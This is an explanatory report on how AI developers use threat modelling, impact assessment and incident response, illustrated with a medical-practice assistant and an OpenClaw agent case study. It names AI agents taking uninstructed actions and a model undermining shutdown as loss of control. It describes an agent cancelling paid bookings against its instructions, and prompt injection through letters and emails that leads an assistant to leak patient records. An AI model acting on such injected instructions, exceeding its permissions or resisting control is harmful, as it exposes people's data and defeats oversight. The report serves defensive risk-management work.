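# Threat Modelling, Impact Assessment and Incident Response in Monitoring AI Systems for Risk

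## What are these three methods, and in what sense do they monitor risk?

Threat modelling, responsible AI impact assessment and incident response are methods that AI developers use to find and track risks in their systems. In threat modelling, a team works out how someone could attack or misuse a system, how the system could fail on its own, and how to prevent these problems. In an impact assessment, the team writes down what the system is for, whom its use affects, what harm could result and how the team plans to address that harm. An incident-response programme consists of the standing staff, procedures and tools that a company uses to receive and investigate reports of problems, contain and repair the damage, and learn from what happened.

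Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* lists all three methods among the practices the company uses to identify and evaluate risks. Microsoft filed the report in April 2025 under a voluntary reporting scheme of the G7 and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It names six practices: threat modelling, responsible AI impact assessments, customer feedback, incident response and learning programmes, external research, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. Microsoft says these inform its planning, its safeguards and its decisions on whether a model or application suits a given use. Because Microsoft was describing its own practice and gave no figures on how many risks each method had found, its answer is good evidence of company policy but weak evidence of how well that policy works.

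### Harm, risk and incident

Suppose a medical practice puts an AI assistant on its website to answer patients' messages and book appointments. A patient writes that he has chest pain, and the assistant offers him a slot next Thursday. He waits, and his condition gets worse. This is a *harm*, meaning damage to people, organisations or society that an AI system causes or contributes to. The assistant was not the only cause, because the patient chose to wait and the practice chose not to have a nurse read the messages.

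A *risk* is a possible harm, judged by how likely it is and how severe it would be. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk in nearly the same way, as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *Govern*, a page of NIST guidance that accompanies the framework, describes a typical approach as multiplying estimated impact by estimated likelihood and placing the score on a scale, which may be as simple as red, amber and green.

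If the assistant handles 20,000 messages a month and mistakes an emergency for a routine request in one of every 2,000, it misjudges ten patients a month. The practice can check that likelihood by counting. Severity is harder to measure, because there is no agreed unit for comparing delayed treatment of a heart attack with a leaked home address. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) makes a similar complaint about an older scoring scheme that colleagues had attached to the company's threat models. The scheme added numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a judgement look like a calculation.

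A *mitigation* is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. The practice might add a filter that sends every message mentioning certain symptoms to a nurse. If the filter catches nine emergencies in ten, about one patient a month still gets the wrong answer. This is the *residual risk*, the risk left after mitigations are in place. NIST defines it in the *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of its framework that sets out what organisations should do, as the sum of all unmitigated risks, and asks organisations to document it for those who acquire the system and those who use it. Whether one patient a month is acceptable depends on the organisation's *risk tolerance*, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals. NIST deliberately sets no level, so the organisation chooses its own within any limits set by law or regulation.

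An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close enough to need investigation. If a receptionist happens to spot the chest-pain booking and phones the patient in time, the practice has still had an incident, but it has learned about the flaw without anyone being harmed.

Official definitions of an incident can be narrower than the one used here. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. They define a near-miss separately, as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such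 an incident. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, because someone did instruct the agent. Under the definition used here, uninstructed actions and those caused by prompt injection are both incidents if they cause harm or nearly do.

### What "monitoring" means here

NIST describes continuous monitoring as tracking unexpected issues and changes in performance throughout an AI system's life, either in real time or at a set frequency. This includes monitoring how the system behaves in production, which NIST asks organisations to do, but it is broader than watching a live log. In this wider sense, monitoring risk means keeping an up-to-date picture of what could go wrong, from the first design until the system is switched off.

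A log alone cannot provide that picture. The medical practice's log would show the messages, replies and bookings, but not the patient who gave up on the website because she could not understand the English, or an attack that nobody has tried yet.

A thorough study before release is not enough either. According to NIST, some risks are latent at first and grow as a system changes, laboratory results can differ from what happens in real use, and a company that deploys someone else's model may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. Microsoft argues in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that static assessments work less well for agents, because an agent's risk depends on how its builders combine models, tools and permissions, and on how its behaviour changes through use and memory. Microsoft describes its recent work as part of a shift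 from one-time assessments towards continuous governance.

Threat modelling and impact assessment mainly deal with events that have not happened yet. Each produces a document that does not change as the system does, so it contributes to monitoring only if someone revisits it. If the practice lets its assistant read referral letters from other doctors, for example, the old threat model is out of date. It has no entry for a letter with hidden instructions to send out another patient's records.

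NIST therefore suggests regular impact assessments at key stages, timed according to how often the system is updated. Microsoft says its security reviews typically take place during initial design, before release phases or major updates, and at least once a year. Such a schedule is weakest when nobody classes a risky change as major. For example, letting an assistant read one more kind of document may look like a small feature to its developers.

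Incident response starts from an event, such as a complaint, an alarm or a report from an outside researcher. It supplies observations that the two forward-looking methods lack, although it comes too late for the person already harmed. Its findings should feed back into those methods. Microsoft says it uses what it learns from monitoring and incidents in later risk assessments, and NIST lists public incident reports among the evidence for judging how likely an impact is. In the example, the chest-pain booking should lead the practice to revise its estimate of one mistake in 2,000 messages, and perhaps to ask which other symptoms the filter misses.

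### Where the methods come from

Threat modelling comes from software security. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* describes Ed Amoroso's 1994 work on attack trees as one of the better-known early attempts to structure the activity. Attack trees are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. Microsoft's first documented method appeared in *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which gave the company's product teams a list of six kinds of threat, known as STRIDE, to check during design. Microsoft later built threat modelling into its Security Development Lifecycle, the process that governs the security of its products, and has since added guidance for AI systems.

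In threat modelling, a team answers four questions: what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did the job well enough. *Threat modeling* (Wuyts and Joosen, 2020) takes these questions from Shostack. Shostack also observed that "threat" can mean either the attacker or the thing that might go wrong, and that a "threat model" can be a set of security requirements or an analysis of a design. AI developers have added the catastrophic-risk threat model, an account of the steps from a model's capability to large-scale harm.

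Impact assessment came to AI from outside computer security. Planners write environmental assessments of roads and dams, and organisations that handle personal data write privacy assessments, both while there is still time to change the project. Microsoft had a more direct model in human rights impact assessments. The company commissioned one on AI in 2018, the year before it wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI. It commissioned another on generative AI in 2024.

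The assessor in this tradition starts with the people affected, who may never use the system. NIST also warns that the communities an AI system may harm are not always its direct users. If the practice's assistant tends to give later appointments to patients who write in poor English, those patients lose out even though nobody has attacked the system and it is working as built. A team looking only for attackers could easily miss this.

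Incident response took its modern form after the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988. According to Communications of the ACM, the network was so slow by the next day that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Researchers at several universities analysed the program separately, while two scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped them check and share their fixes. The first Computer Emergency Response Team began at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, and gave the team the job of connecting experts, affected users and government authorities. By 1990 there were enough such teams to need their own organisation, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

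In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) proposes that AI developers adopt threat modelling and incident response from security, along with design review and penetration testing, the security equivalent of red teaming. Engineers can in principle verify mathematically that a program behaves as intended, but this often takes more work than writing the program, so most software is not verified. Security teams accept that some flaws will get through and work on mitigation, detection and response. Galinkin sees AI ethics in a similar position. Measures of fairness are hard to build into training and rarely remove all the harm, and a developer can manipulate explanations of a model's decisions so that a biased model looks fair.

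The limit of the analogy is clearest in incident response. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, but in the control incidents that the US agencies defined in 2026, the AI system is the source, as National Law Review points out. A company's AI assistant can give dangerous advice even if no intruder has gained access. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a two-part revision of its incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

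### Map, measure, manage and govern

Many organisations use the vocabulary of NIST's framework to fit such methods together. NIST published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress, and its use is voluntary. The framework divides the work into four functions. *Map* means establishing the setting in which a system will operate and identifying its risks. *Measure* means assessing those risks, with numbers where possible. *Manage* means deciding which risks to treat first and acting on them, including when something goes wrong. *Govern* means setting the policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance on which the other functions depend.

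NIST expects most users to begin with mapping once governance is in place, and then to move back and forth between the functions rather than complete them in order. For the medical practice, mapping would identify the danger of a mishandled emergency, measuring would produce the rate of one in 2,000, and managing would cover both the symptom filter and the plan for what to do if it fails. Governing would include naming the person who can switch the assistant off. NIST also asks organisations to record the risks that they cannot or will not measure, so that nobody assumes an unmeasured risk is low.

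The framework is under revision. NIST states that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This matters to anyone who uses the harms mentioned in the framework to decide what to look for.

Threat modelling belongs mainly to mapping, where Microsoft places it. Impact assessment does too, since one of NIST's mapping tasks is to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact on individuals, communities and society. The mitigation plans in an impact assessment are then used in managing. Incident response is part of managing, where NIST asks for processes to track, respond to and recover from incidents and to inform the people affected. Lessons from incidents also inform the next round of mapping. All three methods need governing, because reports of harm achieve little unless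 someone is responsible for reading them.

When Microsoft described in 2026 how it identifies and prioritises risks, it named threat modelling, red teaming, customer feedback, incident response and external research, as it had in its 2025 filing, but left out impact assessments. It called the list "a mix of practices", so the omission does not show that it had stopped doing them. The company had also just rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, which now begins by requiring teams to "know" the technology they are building and to determine which of its capabilities or uses need further assessment.

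Red teaming and evaluation often accompany these methods. Red teaming tests a system in practice, which can confirm suspected weaknesses and reveal others that nobody had thought to list. Evaluation systematically tests a system on many cases to estimate how often a failure occurs and how much a mitigation reduces it.

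## How is an AI product threat-modelled, and how much does that find?

To threat-model a product, a team diagrams the system, marks its trust boundaries, lists what needs protecting, asks what can go wrong, ranks the threats, assigns mitigations and checks that the mitigations work. All of these steps apply to the medical practice's assistant, but AI makes several of them harder.

### From a drawing to a list of fixes

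The drawing is usually a *data-flow diagram*, which has four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes such as running programs, data stores such as databases, and the data flows between them. In the practice's diagram, the patient is an external entity, the language model and the booking service are processes, the calendar and the patient records are data stores, and the messages and bookings are data flows.

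The team also writes down its assumptions, because these determine which threats apply. If patients have to log in before they can write to the assistant, the team must think about stolen passwords. If no login is required, anyone can claim to be any patient without stealing a password.

*Trust boundaries* are the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. One is between the public website and the model, since anyone can type anything into the website, and another is between the model and the patient records. If the assistant reads referral letters, the team also needs a boundary between the letters and the model, because the practice did not write them.

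The next step is to identify the *assets*, the things worth protecting. For ordinary software these are mostly data, passwords and the service itself. For AI systems, Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, adds users' safety, their trust in the system's answers, and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions. Microsoft argues that teams often protect these abstract assets too little, even though failures in protecting them cause the most lasting damage.

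The team then asks what could go wrong at each point in the diagram. Suppose it realises that a referral letter could carry hidden instructions to send out another patient's record. It ranks this threat high, because nobody can take back a leaked medical record. It decides that the assistant may open only the record of the patient who is logged in, and assigns someone to build that limit. To check the fix, a tester puts a harmless instruction in a dummy letter and watches whether the assistant tries to open a second record.

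Teams can easily neglect the last step, since the document looks finished once every threat has a mitigation next to it. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter guide from Microsoft, lists as one sign of success that teams pair each risk with a mitigation they can act on instead of only documenting it.

### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE, a list of threats that Microsoft introduced in 1999, helps a team work out what can go wrong. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. The examples concern the medical practice.

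| Category | Meaning | Example with the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program successfully poses as another | Someone poses as a patient and asks the assistant when her next appointment is |
| Tampering | Someone modifies the system's resources without permission | Someone alters the advice pages that the assistant reads, so it gives patients wrong information |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | A patient denies cancelling an appointment, and the log does not show whether she or the assistant did it |
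| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | The assistant includes one patient's test results in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable to its users | A flood of very long messages uses up the practice's budget for the model, and patients get no answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system normally protects | A patient's message gets the assistant to use a permission meant only for staff |

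A team can apply these categories to the product as a whole or to each element of the diagram in turn. Going element by element takes longer but is less likely to miss something. The team checks external entities, such as patients, for spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six. Microsoft's method also came with *threat trees*, which break each category down into more specific threats, so the team does not rely only on its own imagination.

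STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection. An attacker can use hidden instructions in a letter to carry out several of the STRIDE threats, such as information disclosure if the assistant sends out a record, or elevation of privilege if it uses a staff permission. A team that knows STRIDE but has never heard of prompt injection can therefore work through every element of the diagram and still miss it. The chest-pain booking does not fit any of the six categories, because nobody attacked the system.

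### What became of DREAD

In DREAD, Microsoft's early method for ranking threats, a team scored each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then combined the scores. Shostack criticised DREAD in 2008, after Microsoft had stopped using it, for adding numbers without defining their scales. One engineer could give a flaw a 3 for discoverability and another an 8, and the method had no way to settle who was right.

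Microsoft now has a "bug bar" for AI, which lists types of flaw and their severity levels. It covers both security vulnerabilities and problems with the content a system produces. Engineers may still disagree about a flaw, but they can judge it against the same written descriptions.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) considered DREAD for their analysis of a healthcare assistant but rejected it because it lacks standardised scoring and rarely connects to known vulnerabilities. They instead chose the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws. Its exploitability score reflects factors such as how complex an attack is, what access the attacker needs first, and whether it requires action by a user.

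Earlier researchers had found that CVSS scores vary too little when applied to single attacks on language models, so Nagaraja and Bahsi scored whole attack paths, from the attacker's first foothold to the final harm. They found that many threats passed through a few shared points in the system, so a defence at one of those points could weaken several attacks at once.

### Why AI strains the method

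Microsoft says AI does not fit traditional threat modelling well because its outputs vary, text can act as a command, and agents have tools and memory.

An engineer can trace the path of an ordinary program because it usually does the same thing with the same input. A generative model may give different answers to the same message, so the team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare outcomes that would do serious harm. That range also depends on the user, because models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultures. The medical practice would learn little from a test in standard English about how the assistant will treat a patient who writes in Somali.

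The second problem weakens the trust boundaries. Ordinary software treats untrusted input as data, but a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, and developers train it to be helpful and compliant. The team can draw a line on the diagram between a referral letter and the practice's own instructions, but both end up in the same prompt. Microsoft therefore tells teams to treat the process that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, and to assume a high risk by default wherever outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions.

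Tools and memory let a failure spread. If an assistant that only answers questions misreads a patient's letter, it gives a bad answer, but an agent might also change a booking, email the patient and save the mistake to its memory, where it affects the next conversation.

Because of these problems, Microsoft advises teams to map the system as it really works, since design documents tend to simplify it, and to decide early which actions the system must never take. It also advises them to consider accidents, such as a user treating a guess as an expert's opinion, as well as attacks. Most of the mitigations it recommends do not depend on the model behaving well, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, restricting which outside services it can contact, and asking a person to approve risky or irreversible actions. These are meant to limit the damage when the model gets something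 wrong, and Microsoft expects some risk to remain.

Microsoft says these controls add development work, slow responses and take up staff time for reviews and approvals. The staff time would matter most to a small medical practice, since it bought the assistant to save its receptionists time.

Microsoft also departs from the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that this fails for very large systems, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, and because teams are tempted to dismiss a severe threat if it seems unlikely. It recommends that teams rank threats by impact and use likelihood to shape the response. A rare but severe failure might go to a human reviewer, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

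The argument about frequency depends on scale. A one-in-a-million event happens thousands of times a day only if a system handles billions of interactions a day. At 20,000 messages a month, the medical practice would expect one about every four years. Microsoft's other point applies to small systems too, because a severe threat needs a plan even if the practice never expects to use it.

### Threats to agents, and the catalogues that list them

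Microsoft has also introduced threat-modelling techniques for agents, covering risks such as tool misuse, permission escalation, memory poisoning and cross-agent interference. In the medical practice, tool misuse might mean that the assistant cancels a whole morning's appointments because of one patient's message. Permission escalation might let a patient reach staff notes through an assistant that is allowed to read them. Memory poisoning means getting a system to store something false, such as that a patient has no allergies. Cross-agent interference could occur if a billing agent treated a note from the booking agent as an approved instruction.

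Microsoft has made these techniques part of its Security Development Lifecycle and its Responsible AI Standard, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on them. The attendance figure measures how widely Microsoft has taught the techniques, not how many threats the engineers later found.

Several organisations publish catalogues of threats that a team can check its system against. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a Top 10 for applications built on large language models, which includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning giving a model more power or independence than is safe. OWASP added a guide to threats against agents in February 2025 and a separate Top 10 for agents that December. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a regularly updated knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use against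 AI systems. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents it interacts with, and the team looks for threats within each layer and between layers.

No catalogue covers every threat. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged that ATLAS does not cover threats involving multiple agents and tools, and that OWASP covers them only in part. They also gave Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven criteria, so the comparison is better read as a vendor's case for its product than as an independent test.

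*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. It also automates the analysis by having several AI models that can read images examine a diagram of the system separately, then having another model combine their findings into one threat model. In one example, a model found one threat before the researchers trained it for this task and three afterwards.

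The evidence for ASTRIDE's accuracy is thin. The researchers trained the models on about 1,200 automatically generated records. They evaluated the models with training curves and worked examples, but did not count how many threats the models identified correctly, identified wrongly or missed. The curves also suggest that the models partly memorised their training data, which would make them less reliable on unfamiliar systems.

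### A worked case: a personal agent on OpenClaw

A catalogue lists threats such as prompt injection, but not how much damage they could do in a particular product. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for assessing that damage and demonstrates it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent.

In the imagined scenario, a developer runs a small online booking platform alone and uses the agent as an assistant. The developer gives it instructions through a chat app, and it answers customers' support emails. It can run commands, browse the web, read and change files, send messages and store memories. It can also reach the live database of customer details, bookings and invoices. By default, the agent runs without a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

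The researchers start by identifying seven assets, including the database, the messaging accounts and the platform's customers. They then rate, as low, moderate or high, how badly the business would suffer if each asset were exposed, altered or made unavailable. This produces nine scenarios, eight of them high-impact. The researchers also choose four threat sources that could realistically cause such harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

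For each scenario, they draw an attack tree with the harm at the top. In their main example, the harm is a malicious customer stealing other customers' personal data. To do this, the customer must manipulate the model and get the data out of the system. Below each of these two objectives, the tree lists the techniques that could achieve it, and below each technique, the specific routes that exist in this agent. For example, a customer can try to manipulate the model with instructions hidden in a support email, because the agent reads those emails.

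The researchers then estimate how likely each route is to succeed, given the attacker's skill and the controls in place. They assume that an attacker will take the easiest route to each objective, so each objective gets that route's likelihood. Since the attacker must achieve both objectives, the whole scenario gets the lower of the two likelihoods. A matrix combines this likelihood with the impact to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

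| Scenario | Score by default | Change to the system | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' data | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' data | 9 | Limits on email recipients and checks on the agent's replies, in addition to the sandbox | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

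The sandbox does not lower the score for data theft. It stops the agent from sending data with a command, but the agent's email and chat functions run outside the sandbox and can still send it. The score falls only when the developer also restricts who can receive the agent's emails and removes suspicious links from its replies. The customer is just as likely to manipulate the model after these changes, but the manipulated model has no easy way to send the data out.

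The scenario with the corrupted records involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive wrong notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. Read-only access prevents this, but it also stops the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. As an alternative, the researchers suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect.

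The scores are expert judgements. The researchers did not attack a running agent before and after each change, so a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. Three is the lowest score their matrix allows for a high-impact scenario, so a fairly good fix and a nearly perfect one can get the same score. The matrix also gives a 3 to a frequent, low-impact event, so a rare disaster and a common nuisance can rank equally, which Microsoft warns against. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact.

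The tree is more useful than the numbers because it shows which routes to customer data are still open after a developer has installed a sandbox and might reasonably think the data is safe. Anyone who disagrees with a rating can also find it on the tree and argue about that one route.

### How many threats do teams find?

Security professionals widely recommend threat modelling, but few studies examine how organisations use it, according to *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024). The most detailed figures on STRIDE come from Scandariato and colleagues (2015), who observed 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree as they analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. The study was descriptive and had no comparison group using another method or none.

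In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, more training than most of Microsoft's own practitioners received at the time. Two security experts then listed the threats from Microsoft's threat trees that applied to the system and compared each team's report with that list.

On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 wrong ones and overlooked 39. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and their accuracy was similar. Across the whole study, 19–24% of the threats teams reported were wrong, and teams overlooked 64–69% of the threats that applied.

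Results varied widely around the averages. One team found only 8 correct threats, while another found 53 and missed just 2, although it also reported 15 wrong ones. Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Engineers' confidence in their company's threat model is therefore weak evidence that it is complete.

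The exercise still improved the students' work. When the four third-year teams were asked to write security requirements for user login before using STRIDE, they all assumed that some login system existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. The researchers call this observation preliminary because it rests on only four teams, but it suggests that a team can miss most of the threats on the list and still design a safer system than it would have without the analysis.

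In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared STRIDE with a version that considers risk first, this time in industry rather than the classroom. They saw no difference in productivity or in how early participants found high-priority threats. But the group that considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats in total and worked out attacks in more detail, while the other group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. The order of the steps may therefore affect which threats a team finds.

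Other changes to the method seem to matter less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared a version that examines each element of the diagram with one that examines each interaction between elements. The 45 students showed no significant difference in accuracy or speed. The original experiment had found a difference in how many threats its students overlooked, but the replication did not set out to measure this.

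Overlooked threats are the hardest part to measure, because researchers need a complete list to count them against. According to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), that list is often a reference model written by an expert, who may also have missed something. Scandariato and colleagues used Microsoft's threat trees, so a threat that was missing from the trees could not count as overlooked. For an AI system, a list as old as those trees would leave out prompt injection, so researchers using it would not count prompt injection as overlooked when a team missed it.

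### Testing the newer methods on an AI product

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) compares three threat-modelling techniques designed for AI. The researchers applied each technique to a real system at a small German company. The system reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports, and the researchers concentrated on the four processes that involve AI. They then checked which risks each technique had found, out of the nine in OWASP's Top 10 for language models that applied to the system.

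A technique based on STRIDE found three of the nine: leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and attacks that use up the system's resources. It missed prompt injection, although the system reads emails from outside the company. ADMIn, which organises threats around attacks on a system's data, model and inputs, found those three and prompt injection. So did ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on published threat catalogues.

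All three techniques missed the other five risks: weaknesses in the supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaks of the system's instructions, and misinformation. Several of these matter greatly in practice. The company is exposed to supply chain weaknesses because it buys its language model from an outside supplier. Excessive agency resembles the problem that Van hamme and colleagues found decisive in OpenClaw, where most of the improvement came from reducing what the agent could do.

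Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated the techniques. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every question, including how much effort it would take. One wrote of data leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They also wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing task tracker, without which a small company may never use even a good technique.

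The study covers one system at one company, and the researchers did the analysis themselves, so it does not show what the company's own engineers would have found. The researchers also matched threats to OWASP's categories cautiously, which may have made the techniques look slightly worse. But the Top 10 is short and well known, and a technique that finds at most four of its nine relevant risks is unlikely to do better with risks that nobody has listed yet.

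### Does a threat model go stale?

A threat model goes out of date when the product changes, and some changes to an AI product do not look like design changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that changing a prompt template, a memory policy or the list of available tools can reopen leaks that developers had already closed, even without retraining the model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that operate a computer. Websites and extensions change around the agent, and its controls can stop working before anyone notices.

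The usual reply is to repeat the analysis whenever something changes. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) recommends periodic reviews, plus an update when the team plans a new feature, after a security incident, and when an attack on another product might also work on this one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds new evaluation results and the release of a much more capable model. It warns against relying only on a fixed schedule, which is too slow when things change quickly and wastes effort when they do not.

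Repeating the whole analysis takes a lot of time. The first ten teams in the study by Scandariato and colleagues each needed 25 hours of work on average, half of it for writing up. For a product that changes every week, that would take more than half of one person's working time. A team can save time by repeating only the part that a change affects, if it knows which part that is. The workshop report suggests recording every assumption with its evidence and the team's confidence in it. If the medical practice had written down that its assistant reads only messages from the website, it would see at once which threats to reconsider when it planned to let the assistant read referral letters. An attack tree helps in a similar way, because a new technique belongs on a particular branch.

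Teams can also automate some of the work. Microsoft has released software that turns written rules for an agent into tests, which developers can run after each update. These tests show whether an old mitigation still works, but they do not look for new threats. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that an AI model should update the threat model every time a developer asks for a new feature. In ThreMoLIA, another proposal, a language model drafts a list of threats from design documents and earlier threat models, and the draft then goes through a quality check.

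It is not yet clear how far teams can trust such tools. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight language models in 52 configurations on the narrower task of sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories, and some of the answers were invalid. Finding threats is harder than sorting them. A team that relies on a tool for every update may also have nobody left who knows the system well enough to notice what the tool missed.

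Frequent updates keep a threat model current if the team notices each important change and has time to respond. They do not help with threats that the technique misses every time. After every change, the medical practice could repeat any of the three techniques that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested and still not learn that its assistant has more permissions than it needs.

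## How do developers model catastrophic misuse and loss of control?

Developers of the most capable AI models also draw up catastrophic-risk threat models. These start from a large-scale harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and work back through the steps that would lead to it, whereas a product threat model starts from a diagram of one system. The developer asks who or what would cause the harm, which capability they would need from the model, what else would have to happen, and which steps a safeguard could block.

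Most of these steps happen outside the developer's own systems. The medical practice's threat model covers its calendar, its patient records and the letters its assistant reads. The company that trained the underlying model could not learn from this threat model whether a criminal could use the underlying model to write malicious software. That depends on the model, what the criminal can already do and how well the victims defend themselves. The model may also be working as built when it helps the criminal, so there may be no fault in the product to find.

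The two kinds of threat model also lead to different decisions. A product team uses its diagram to choose fixes, while a model developer uses the chain to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for and how strong safeguards must be before release.

### Microsoft's framework, from screening to release

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its current version of February 2026, covers the company's most advanced models. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024. Microsoft tracks five capabilities:

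- helping someone develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- helping someone carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, meaning that a model completes expert-level tasks alone, including AI research
- loss of control, where a model undermines people's ability to direct, change or shut it down
- harmful manipulation, where a model strategically distorts people's behaviour or beliefs at scale

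Microsoft and outside experts model the risk from each capability. They identify which scenarios and attackers matter most, how an AI model might raise or lower the risk, and which technical bottlenecks hold attackers back today. If the AI model clearly cannot help with a bottleneck, Microsoft can rule out that scenario early. It uses the remaining scenarios to guide its red teaming and evaluations.

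Microsoft first screens models for early signs of danger, which it calls leading indicators. It uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to measure six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning with tools and advanced software engineering. Microsoft considers these abilities precursors of the capabilities it tracks. It typically uses only benchmarks on which the best models score below 70%, because a test that every model passes cannot reveal an improvement. Microsoft runs the screening at several points during training, before release and at least every six months. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned, or trained further, with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

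This evidence is indirect. A small amount of fine-tuning on specialised material could give a model a dangerous skill without improving its general reasoning. Microsoft plans to move towards testing directly for the dangerous capabilities as these tests mature.

A model that shows frontier capabilities then goes through a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out everything it can do by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts, and connecting it to tools or other agents. How hard they try depends on the resources that attackers in the threat model would have. Microsoft also considers how much more the model would help people than existing tools do, including models that anyone can download.

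The company then gives the model a risk level for each capability. The table summarises the levels it has defined.

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
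| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks for a low-skilled person | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with help when complex errors arise |
| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks to someone of low to medium skill | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level |
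| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert group defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium risk under its ordinary AI rules. A model rated high or critical requires further review and mitigations, as well as stronger protection against theft. Security for high-risk models must be able to withstand most cybercrime groups and insiders. Microsoft acknowledges that security practices for critical-risk models still need to mature.

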